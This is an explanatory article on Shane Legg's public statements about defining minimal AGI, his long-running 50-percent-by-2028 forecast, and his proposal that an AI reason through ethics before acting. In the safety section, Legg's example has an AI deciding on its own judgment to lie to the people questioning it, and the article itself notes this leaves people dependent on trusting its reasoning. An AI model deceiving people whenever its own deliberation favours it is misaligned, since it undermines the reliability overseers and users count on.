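# Shane Legg's public statements on AGI timelines and safety, 2024–2025

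## Who Shane Legg is and what Legg means by "minimal AGI"

Shane Legg is a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014, and Legg is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the breadth of human cognition, though people disagree about how much breadth and skill the term requires. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence for any agent. Since 2009 he has forecast that human-level AI will arrive around 2028.

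Legg's public record for 2024 is thin. The main item is *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper presenting Levels of AGI, a rating scheme that Legg had helped to write the year before. In April 2025 Legg was a coauthor of Google DeepMind's long paper on technical AGI safety. The fullest statement came on 11 December 2025 in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), an interview by the mathematician Hannah Fry for Google DeepMind: The Podcast. Much of it develops ideas from *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published with a transcript. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that in September 2026 Legg became managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a new venue for essays on AGI.

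### A name without a definition

In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he "didn't love it tremendously" but came to think it better than the other suggestions.

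Legg meant the term "AGI" as the name of a field. Most AI programs of the time did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and there was no good word for the older ambition of building a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. Then people online began asking when AGI would arrive, which treated it as a kind of machine and so required a definition. Legg told Fry that perhaps he should have given one at the start, though he does not regret the name.

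Mark Gubrud had used the term first, in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security, but neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of it until years later. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could take the place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Legg sees a similarity to his own current definition, which also concerns the work a machine can do but does not require it to match the brain's complexity.

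### From a formula to a human yardstick

The thesis of 2008 had started somewhere much more abstract. Put an agent, written π, into every environment μ that a computer program could generate, and take the total reward V(π, μ) that the agent can expect to earn in each. Then add up the results, giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An agent scores highly by doing well across many environments, especially simple ones. The formula does not refer to people.

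Legg described two problems with the measure to Patel. The first is that nobody can compute K, which the score depends on. The second, which is worse, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it, called the "reference machine". Chess is a very short program on a machine with a built-in instruction for it, so it counts for much more there than on a machine without one. Theory does not determine which machine is correct, so the choice of machine is a free parameter that changes which tasks matter.

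Legg fixed the parameter by looking at what people care about. Human intelligence certainly exists, it has changed the world, and everybody has some idea of what it is. One could in principle choose a reference machine that favours environments like the human one, but it is simpler to ask whether a machine can match people. Legg now asks this question, giving up universality for a test that somebody could run.

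### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

By December 2025, Legg was describing two levels of AGI measured against human ability, with a vaguer range above them. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". Legg argues that with a lower bar, the machine would still fail at things anyone would expect of a person. With a much higher one, many people would fall short too, which is awkward because people are the standard example of general intelligence.

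Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including what exceptional people can do, such as develop a new theory in physics or compose a great symphony. Legg separates it from minimal AGI because a machine that can do what people typically do might still lack whatever makes exceptional work possible, in which case its builders would not yet know, as he puts it, all the recipes.

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has the generality of AGI and is somehow far beyond what humans can reach. Legg acknowledges that this is vague, and told Fry that every definition he had tried ran into significant problems, though "Levels of AGI" clearly defines ASI as a general system that outperforms all humans at a wide range of tasks.

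Legg also defines AGI separately from its consequences, whereas some people define it by the economic growth it would bring. In his view, minimal AGI is the point in history when machines belong in a similar category to human minds. Reaching it need not revolutionise anything, since the typical person is not an Einstein. In 2023 he had put more weight on the economics, telling Patel that human-level AI would be transformative because machines could do the cognitive work in the economy. The two remarks are compatible, because a million cheap workers of typical ability could transform an economy.

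### How to test for it

Legg would first test the AI on a set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers already know how people typically perform. The AI has to reach that level on every task. If it does, a team of people then gets a month or two, with permission to look inside the system, to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. The AI fails if they find one; otherwise, Legg would say that for most practical purposes minimal AGI is here.

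The worst result determines the outcome of the test, whereas the 2008 formula was a weighted sum, so strong performance in one environment could make up for poor performance in another.

Suppose a hypothetical model passes 5,000 tasks, none longer than an hour. The team then gives it a simulated job in the accounts office of a small firm. In the first week, a supervisor explains that one supplier habitually bills twice. A typical recruit slips up once or twice and then remembers. The model handles the supplier's bills correctly that day, while the explanation is still in its context window (the text it can take into account at one time), but in the third week it pays a duplicate bill. The team confirms that ordinary recruits do learn this, so the model is not a minimal AGI, even though it passed the 5,000 tasks.

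Its developer might give the model a notebook to consult every morning. If it then does as well as the recruits, that should count, since Legg's definition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Slower learning is harder to check. Many typical people can learn a trade in a year, but a team with two months cannot watch a machine learn one at that pace.

### Levels of AGI

The scheme Legg coauthored in 2023 rates a system on two axes. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and is graded as either narrow or general. The examples below come from Morris and colleagues and mostly date from 2023.

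| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Human-in-the-loop computing |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
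| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved (ASI) |

A separate scale covers autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, because a developer may choose to give a capable system little freedom.

Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" best matches many older definitions, including Legg's, but the match is loose. A Competent AGI has to reach the level of the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks (for English prose, the comparison group is people fluent in English). A minimal AGI has to reach the level of typical people on *all* the tasks that people can typically do. Minimal AGI therefore requires more breadth but less depth, and neither standard implies the other. A system that outdid the median professional in nine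 tasks out of ten but failed at something any adult can do could arguably count as a Competent AGI, but not as a minimal AGI. Conversely, a minimal AGI need not write software well, since most people cannot.

The paper also does not fully adopt the single-failure rule. It says the pass mark for generality would be a very high percentage of tasks but would "probably not be 100%", because individual humans are inconsistent too and are still generally intelligent. A few lines earlier, it says that a system can be shown not to be an AGI at a given level simply by identifying tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. On the podcast, Legg takes this second position without allowing for a pass mark below 100%.

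Others have criticised the scheme for different reasons. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality should not be a binary property. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses a graded scale instead, with one grade requiring success across most human cognitive domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels with making it harder to move a single goalpost, but points out that there is no fixed procedure for revising them and that the choice of benchmarks is still tied to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. The same concern applies to Legg's battery, since somebody has to choose the tasks and Google DeepMind has an interest in the result.

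### The rivals, and the trouble with Legg's own definition

Fry put several competing definitions to Legg. One was a checklist of tasks or an exam, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions across the humanities and sciences. Legg replied that someone might build a system that does exactly those tasks but still fails at basic things almost anybody can do. Another was the ability to turn $100,000 into a million, a test from Legg's fellow founder Suleyman. Legg said that a lot of people would struggle with that, and that a trading algorithm might manage it but be unable to do anything else.

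Fry's other example was a machine that can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. In their paper on levels, Morris and colleagues object that this kind of task needs a robot body, and they do not want to make physical skill a condition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues like the definition's focus on results, but complain that some intelligent activity has no clear price and that measuring economic value seems to require releasing the system first.

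Leaving physical tasks out of the definition is more contestable than it looks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Her account suggests that these definitions are limited to "cognitive" tasks partly because AI is better at them.

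Morris and colleagues, Legg included, observe that Legg's definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?" Nobody can list everything that people can do, as Legg conceded to Patel. The months of searching for failures are meant to make up for this, but the verdict then depends on how clever and patient the searchers are. Even if one team finds no failure, a second team might.

The single-failure rule is harder to defend. If a person has a 99% chance of success on each of 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of a perfect record is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Almost everyone would therefore fail a test made up entirely of tasks that people can typically do. Legg could reply that testers should score each task over many attempts, so that slips average out and only steady failures count. This would fit his remark that a minimal AGI no longer fails in ways that would be surprising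 in a person. But somebody would then have to decide what counts as a slip, and that decision may greatly affect whether a system passes.

Even if slips are ignored, a system that does expert work in law and medicine might fail to qualify as minimal AGI because it cannot read a certain kind of diagram. That seems fair as a judgment of whether machines have matched human generality, but it is almost useless for predicting how the system will affect the labour market or how dangerous it is. Legg seems to accept this. He told Fry that a system may be superhuman in some respects and fragile in others, and that society needs to know the whole distribution to see the opportunities and risks.

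### The gaps Legg named, and where they stand

In December 2025 Legg said existing systems were not yet minimal AGIs, mainly because they were weak at continual learning and visual reasoning. Continual learning is the ability to pick up skills over an extended period, as people do in a new job. In visual reasoning, models could recognise a car but had trouble judging whether a blue car was larger than a red one or only nearer. They also had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a network diagram.

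Legg had already raised the problem with learning in 2023, when he told Patel that models have something like working memory (the context window) and something like the slow learning of the cortex (the trained weights), but nothing like the hippocampus, which lets a person hear a name once and recall it the next day. He expected the fix to come from changes to the architecture. In 2025 he outlined a possible fix, which was to store new information in a retrieval system and then gradually train it back into the underlying model. He thought more data of the right kind would help with visual reasoning. He saw no fundamental obstacle in either year, and in 2025 he expected such gaps to close over a number of years.

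It is difficult to say how far these gaps had closed by late 2026, partly because the tests are poor. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg as last author, lists learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition among the areas where benchmark coverage has large gaps. Perception is better covered, but many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

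The paper divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes that testers give an AI private tasks for each faculty, with outside auditors checking the tasks and the results. The testers would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and plot where the AI falls in the human distribution. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build the missing tests.

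An AI above the human median in all ten faculties would be the closest equivalent in Burnell and colleagues' framework to a minimal AGI, but the two are not the same. The simplest scoring method they discuss combines many tasks into one result per faculty, so an average can hide an unusual failure that would disqualify the system under Legg's rule. The framework also doesn't include an adversarial search for such failures. Burnell and colleagues decline to declare AGI even for a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty, since no sample of people captures everything that humans can do.

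They also want to test the whole system, including its tools, and admit that this is a bit like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Deciding what to test may get harder if, as Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest it may in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, AGI arrives as societies of agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model. Legg defines AGI as an artificial agent, so testers would have to decide whether a society counts as one.

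### "Premature" in September 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature. According to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he granted that such models do impressive things but did not think that Astra met even OpenAI's own definition. This argument is shrewd because it does not require anyone to accept Legg's definition first. But it judges Astra by economically valuable work, the standard that Legg and his coauthors had criticised in 2023, rather than by his own test.

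The DeepMind Institute opened that same week with an essay by Legg, James Manyika and Hassabis. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, they count a machine as AGI only if it has "all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain". They write that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026) adds that they think the technology is still not consistent or creative enough.

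"All the cognitive capabilities of the human brain" can mean every kind of thing that brains do, at an ordinary standard, which would be close to minimal AGI. The more natural reading includes what the best brains do, and the remark about creativity supports it. On that reading, "AGI" here means what Legg calls full AGI, and a machine could pass his battery of tests and the months of searching but still fall short of AGI as his own essay defines it.

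## The forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2028

Legg's forecast predates DeepMind. He told Patel that he formed it around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Legg (2009) put the origin slightly earlier, writing in the year-end blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that 2025 had been his date for roughly human-level AGI for the past ten years.

That post was also his first attempt at a more precise forecast. His most likely year (the mode) stayed at about 2025. His average (the mean) was 2028, because he gave some probability to the years between 2030 and 2040, which pulled the average later. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036, and added that sceptics would deny it had arrived when it did.

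Legg made two more statements in 2011 that do not quite agree. In a written questionnaire for AI researchers, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. At the end of the year, he wrote on his blog that he still predicted a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, barring something like a nuclear war. This distribution is a lopsided bell curve, in this case with a long tail towards later dates.

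The forecast of "50% by 2028" matches the questionnaire better than the blog. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast in December 2025, Legg said that people could see the forecast on his blog from 2009, but the blog gives 2028 as the mean. Because the curve has a long tail of later dates, its median comes before its mean, so the blog implied slightly better than even odds by 2028.

Fry called Legg incredibly consistent, which is nearly right. In February 2022, according to *DeepMind* (2022), a collection of excerpts from an earlier series of the same podcast, Legg put the 50-50 point "somewhere around 2030-ish" and said that if AGI did not come within a decade, it might take three decades. By October 2023, when he spoke to Patel, his forecast was again 50% by 2028. He joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, when he had only ever said 50%. In April 2024 the journalist Guy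 Raz interviewed him for the podcast How I Built This Lab. Raz's episode description, *AI is smarter than you think with Shane Legg of Google DeepMind*, describes Legg as standing by his prediction but includes no year or percentage.

In December 2025 Fry asked Legg whether he was still at 50-50 by 2028, and he said yes, for minimal AGI. The early versions of the forecast were about "roughly human level" AGI, and in 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term. Anyone who took that term to mean a machine that could match the best human scientists would find the 2025 version easier to fulfil than the early ones.

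### The reasoning behind the date

Legg explained his reasoning to Patel in 2023. He took from Kurzweil the claims that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. If both claims are true, an algorithm that improves with more computing power and data becomes more valuable every year, so people have a growing incentive to look for one. Once they find one, the three factors reinforce each other. A better algorithm makes data and computing power more useful, which attracts investment in both, and cheaper computing power makes the existing data more useful too.

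Legg arrived at the date by extending the trends, which suggested that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected major advances to begin then and eventually make AGI possible. By 2023 he thought the field had reached that first step.

This argument explains well why progress sped up when it did. It supports the 2028 date less well, because it gives no basis for estimating how long "eventually" is or for setting the odds at 50 percent.

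Legg also argued rather differently in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, starting from a graph of the fastest supercomputers over 50 years and predicting about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. (The first machine to pass that mark on the standard test did so in 2022.) He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was how to find the right algorithms. His optimism about algorithms came largely from neuroscience. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and Legg saw this as a hint that a workable AGI design could use it too. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill its role.

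Legg did not mention the growth of data in the 2009 post, though it is central to the 2023 account. He may have believed it mattered all along. Either way, the date stayed the same while the published reasons for it changed, which makes it slightly less likely that he based the date on those reasons.

Patel raised the good objection that deep learning models need trillions of tokens (word fragments), far more than any person sees. Someone who takes in 30,000 words a day gets through about 220 million in 20 years, and a trillion tokens is several thousand times that. On this view, exceeding a lifetime's worth of data is a sign that the algorithms learn poorly. Situations with few precedents keep arising, and a system that needs a great many examples of each new thing will struggle in most jobs, however well it does on familiar material.

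Legg's answer was that models lack anything like a hippocampus. The comparison somewhat understates how much data children get, since a word count leaves out what they see and hear. Results from 2026 also count against the broader claim that models cannot cope with novelty. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have been in the training data. But a mathematical problem is fully stated, whereas a new employee has to learn unwritten rules from a handful of examples over several months. The objection still has force for this kind of continual learning, which Legg named as a gap in 2025.

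### What the 2011 curve implied by 2025

A mean and a mode determine a log-normal curve, so the probabilities that Legg's forecast from the end of 2011 implied for later years can be calculated. Legg did not make the calculation that follows.

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the waiting time, then

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2), mode = e^(μ − σ²), and so ln(mean/mode) = 1.5σ².

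Measured in years from the start of 2011, the lognormal distribution has a mean of 17 and a mode of 14, which gives σ² = ln(17/14)/1.5 ≈ 0.129 and σ ≈ 0.36. The median is e^μ ≈ 15.9 years, near the end of 2026. The chance of AGI is 57.1% by the start of 2028 and 63.3% by the end of that year.

But by the time of Fry's interview, 42.9% of the probability lay in the past, and Legg said that minimal AGI had not arrived. That part has to go, and what remains has to be scaled up to 100%:

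- By the start of 2028: (57.1 − 42.9) / (100 − 42.9) ≈ 25%
- By the end of 2028: (63.3 − 42.9) / (100 − 42.9) ≈ 36%

The results depend somewhat on the chosen start date. Legg wrote the post at the very end of 2011, so the start of 2012 is arguably the better choice, and one could also use 2001, when he says he formed the belief. The results depend much more on which of his 2011 statements one uses. The three dates in the questionnaire lie close to a log-normal curve with a median of 17 years from the start of 2011 and a σ of about 0.67, which is far more spread out than the distribution in the post.

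| Version of the forecast | By the start of 2028, as seen in 2011 | By the start of 2028, if no AGI by December 2025 | By the end of 2028, if no AGI by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, counting from 2011 | 57% | 25% | 36% |
| Blog, counting from 2012 | 57% | 26% | 37% |
| Blog, counting from 2001 | 56% | 20% | 29% |
| Questionnaire, counting from 2011 | 50% | 13% | 19% |

Repeating "50-50" in December 2025 was more optimistic than any version of the old forecast. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* points out that AI's failure to arrive should usually weaken one's belief in it only slightly. That is true of the belief that AI will arrive at some point, but a forecast with a fixed deadline should lose more probability, because each year without AGI also leaves less time before the deadline.

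None of this makes Legg's 50% unreasonable. The old curve is adjusted only for the fact that AGI has not arrived since 2011, while Legg had also watched language models appear and improve. To justify moving from 36% to 50%, that evidence has to be about 1.8 times as likely if AGI comes by the end of 2028 as if it does not. Starting from the questionnaire's 19%, it has to be about four times as likely. Both ratios are modest. But someone who ignored the evidence and kept to the 2011 forecast would have given a lower number by 2025, so Legg did change his mind, even though his stated 50% stayed the same.

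### Full AGI and superintelligence

Legg also told Fry that minimal AGI could be one to five years away, and he guessed about two, which would be December 2027. Full AGI, which also covers exceptional human feats, would follow three to six years later, or roughly between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033 if minimal AGI arrives when he guessed. He agreed that full AGI would probably come within a decade.

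He gave no date for superintelligence, but he was sure that human intelligence is not the upper limit. On Google DeepMind: The Podcast he argued for this by comparing the brain with a data centre:

| | Human brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | About 1 million |
| Signalling frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
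| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

Machines already outrun, outlift and see further than people, and Legg expects the same to happen with reasoning.

The comparison does show that human intelligence is unlikely to be the upper limit. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on food and send its signals through living cells, and a machine has none of these constraints.

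The table is much weaker evidence about when machines will overtake people, or by how much, because all four rows measure what goes into thinking rather than the thinking itself. The largest data centres already had advantages of this kind in 2025, yet by Legg's own account the models running in them were not yet minimal AGIs. The first row could even be read as favouring the brain, which does some things on 20 watts that models could not do with far more power, although a data centre also serves a great many people at once.

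The advantages are not independent either, as Legg explained under his 2009 post when a reader asked about energy. A chip's energy use rises with the square of its frequency, he wrote, so 100 processors at a tenth of the speed can do ten times the work for the same energy, if the work divides neatly among them. Neurons are much slower than chips, which is partly why the brain needs so much less power than a data centre.

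If a planning problem doubles in size with each further step of lookahead, ten million times the computing power lets a planner look only about 23 more steps ahead. Better algorithms can often avoid the doubling, but not always. Legg told Fry that computational complexity might keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things, and he treated the speed of the transition as an open question.

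### Twenty engineers for a hundred

Legg predicted that over the next few years AI systems would go from being useful tools to doing economically valuable work, faster in some fields than in others. In software, for example, he said a company that used to need 100 engineers might in a few years need 20 with advanced AI tools. He thought plumbers' jobs were safer, because robots would take longer to become capable and longer still to become cheap. His rule of thumb was that if someone can do a job entirely over the internet with an ordinary laptop, advanced AI can probably do it to some extent.

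AI has become good at programming faster than most people expected. Todd, a writer on AI who scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026, had predicted that models would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. They reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters also expected that AI would take until the end of 2026 to reach 80% reliability on tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April.

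Todd found no large effects of AI on employment or GDP so far, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. At the end of 2025, people were using AI for about 5.7% of work tasks, somewhat more than the 4% that most forecasters had predicted.

This does not refute Legg, who was talking about one occupation over a few years. Software engineers are a small part of the workforce, so their jobs could change a lot without moving the national figures. If 20 engineers can do the work of 100, each produces five times as much, and if customers want five times as much software at the new price, nobody has to leave. Fry took the other 80 to be "no longer needed", which follows only if demand stays the same. Legg spoke of higher productivity and "some disruption" in certain areas.

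### The change of November 2026

Legg raised his estimate on 25 November 2026. In "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", Digg (November 2026) reported that he now put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. The report gives no reason for the change. Two months earlier he had called OpenAI's announcement of the AGI era premature, which is consistent with thinking that AGI had not yet arrived but probably would within 13 months.

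The old forecast's wording, "by 2028", could mean by 31 December 2027 or by the end of 2028. In December 2025, those deadlines were about 25 and 37 months away. Legg's guess of "about two" years suggests that he had the earlier date in mind, though he did not say so.

The rise from 50% to 65% is larger than it looks because almost a year had passed. If Legg meant in December 2025 that minimal AGI had a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and the chance of it arriving in any given month was constant until it arrived, that monthly chance was about 2.8%. At that rate, if it still had not arrived by late November 2026, the chance of it arriving before 2028 would be 31%, so 65% is more than twice what an unchanged forecast would have given. If he had meant 50% by the end of 2028, the figure would be 22%. The blog's curve from 2011 gives about 15%.

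### Other forecasters

People disagreed with Legg from the start. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) thought the forecast was probably wrong. Al Fin argued that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so people building an algorithmic AI would have no working example to copy, but allowed that machines might reach human-level intelligence another way.

Carl Shulman raised a stronger objection in a comment on Legg's post. He argued that to be 90% sure of an 18-year window, Legg needed to explain why other people who knew as much about AI and the brain had reached different conclusions. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had roughly similar estimates, but admitted they were quite likely a biased sample. He wrote of Tenenbaum,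 "Let's hope that he's right."

Demis Hassabis has moved much further than Legg. In March 2022, when Legg was saying 2030 or so, Hassabis said in *DeepMind* that he wouldn't be very surprised to see AGI in the next decade or two. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported, having said three to five earlier in the year. (Other outlets give different earlier figures, so it is unclear how quickly he changed his mind.)

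Hassabis also sets a higher bar. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes testing for this by training a system only on knowledge from 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. His standard is close to what Legg calls full AGI. Hassabis's dates of late 2028 to late 2029 are therefore earlier than the 2030 to 2033 implied by Legg's remarks to Fry, although Legg used to be the more optimistic of the two. Their broad agreement that AGI is near is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because they founded the same company and still work there.

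The record of recent forecasts supports the optimists. Todd found that AI had advanced faster over the previous 18 months than nearly all forecasters predicted. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's AI agents had solved one of those problems, about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. One participant in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* also admitted being too pessimistic about mathematics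 and about the leading laboratories' revenue.

The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Stretching Legg's December 2025 guess of two years in the same way would put minimal AGI between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031. This is only a rough guide, because Todd's rule comes from short forecasts, many of them about benchmark scores and revenue, which anyone can check. Minimal AGI has no such number, and the last few things that people can do and machines cannot may take longer than the trend suggests.

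## Legg's proposal for safe AGI: reasoning about ethics before acting

Even odds of AGI by 2028 leave little time to make it safe, and Legg worried about this before he co-founded DeepMind. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk Legg gave in London on 31 October 2009. On his last slide, Legg predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on brain-like AGI designs, some with access to the supercomputers of the day, but there would still be no practical theory of "Friendly AI". Friendly AI means AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

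In 2009 Legg wrote that betting everything on one design for a provably correct AI meant almost certain failure. He preferred to fund several teams and concentrate on safety once one of them made serious progress. In 2011 he called AI safety a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. He later proposed what he calls System 2 safety, which relies on the AI's own ability to reason.

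### What Legg has said about extinction

In the 2011 questionnaire that contained his forecast, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would play a part, but that it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For within a year, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate.

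He was asked to assume that the AI was badly made, so this range is not his overall estimate of the risk. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of that would halve both figures, to 2.5% and 25%, and then add any risk from well-made AI.

In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

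The statement contains no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. Legg's signature is therefore little evidence of whether his own estimate had changed. His attitude to publicity may have changed, however. In 2011 he thought awareness of the risk was too low, but feared that by the time mainstream researchers took notice, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. In 2023 he signed a statement meant to attract attention.

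### The procedure

In the scheme that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, System 1 is fast, instinctive thinking, such as the rush of anger at an insult. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as considering what would happen if one answered back.

Legg told Patel in 2023 that a language model answering directly is like System 1, because it gives its first response without deliberating. Developers can improve these first answers by having people or another AI rate them and then training the model towards the better ones. He found this helpful but unlikely to be robust, since the training corrects the model in only a limited number of situations out of an enormous number of possible ones. He compared this training to breaking a bad habit.

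He wanted the AI to do what a careful person does with a hard ethical decision:

1. List the actions it could take.
2. Predict the consequences of each, using its world model (its understanding of how things work and how people behave).
3. Judge each action and its consequences against the values that its developers have specified.
4. Choose the most ethical action and carry it out.

People would check the reasoning throughout.

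Legg gave Fry the example of a lie that saves a life. Some bad people are coming to get somebody, and an AI knows where that person is. An AI that simply follows the rule "do not lie" might reveal the hiding place. An AI that deliberates can consider telling the truth, refusing to answer or lying. It can predict that the truth would get the person killed and that a refusal might arouse suspicion. It then weighs honesty against the person's life and decides to lie.

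The example shows why a simple rule can be inadequate, but a rule such as never lying also lets people rely on an AI without knowing how it reasons. If the AI instead lies whenever it concludes that it should, people have to trust its reasoning. Developers could reduce this problem by including some firm rules among the AI's values, since deliberation can involve more than weighing good and bad consequences.

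Legg told Patel that choosing an AGI's values was a matter for society and ethicists rather than a technical problem. He was not sure that an optimal ethics exists, but was confident that people could agree on something much better than the behaviour that pessimists fear from AGI. In 2025 he added that an AI would have to understand how norms differ between cultures.

### The argument of the "System Two Safety" talk

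Legg (2023) argued for this approach in *System Two Safety*, a talk of about five minutes at a workshop on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He asked the audience to tell him afterwards why it was a terrible idea.

By "AGI" he meant what he now calls minimal AGI. A safe AGI, he said, should be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He agreed that developers should aim higher than this, but such a person would not try to turn the world into paperclips. (This refers to a thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal.)

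He then named three properties that any safe AGI must have:

- **A good world model.** It needs at least a human-level understanding of actions and their consequences, of language, and of people and their ethics. Without this, a powerful agent will make mistakes that no competent person would make.
- **Good reasoning.** It has to reason robustly at a human level or better, for the same reason.
- **Specified values.** Its developers have to tell it clearly which values and ethics to follow, since the alternative is a powerful agent whose values nobody has specified.

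Legg thought AI models might have the first two of these properties within a few years. He did not think the third would be too hard if developers wanted fairly normal human values. A model with a good understanding of people already represents many ethical outlooks, so developers would only have to direct it to a common one.

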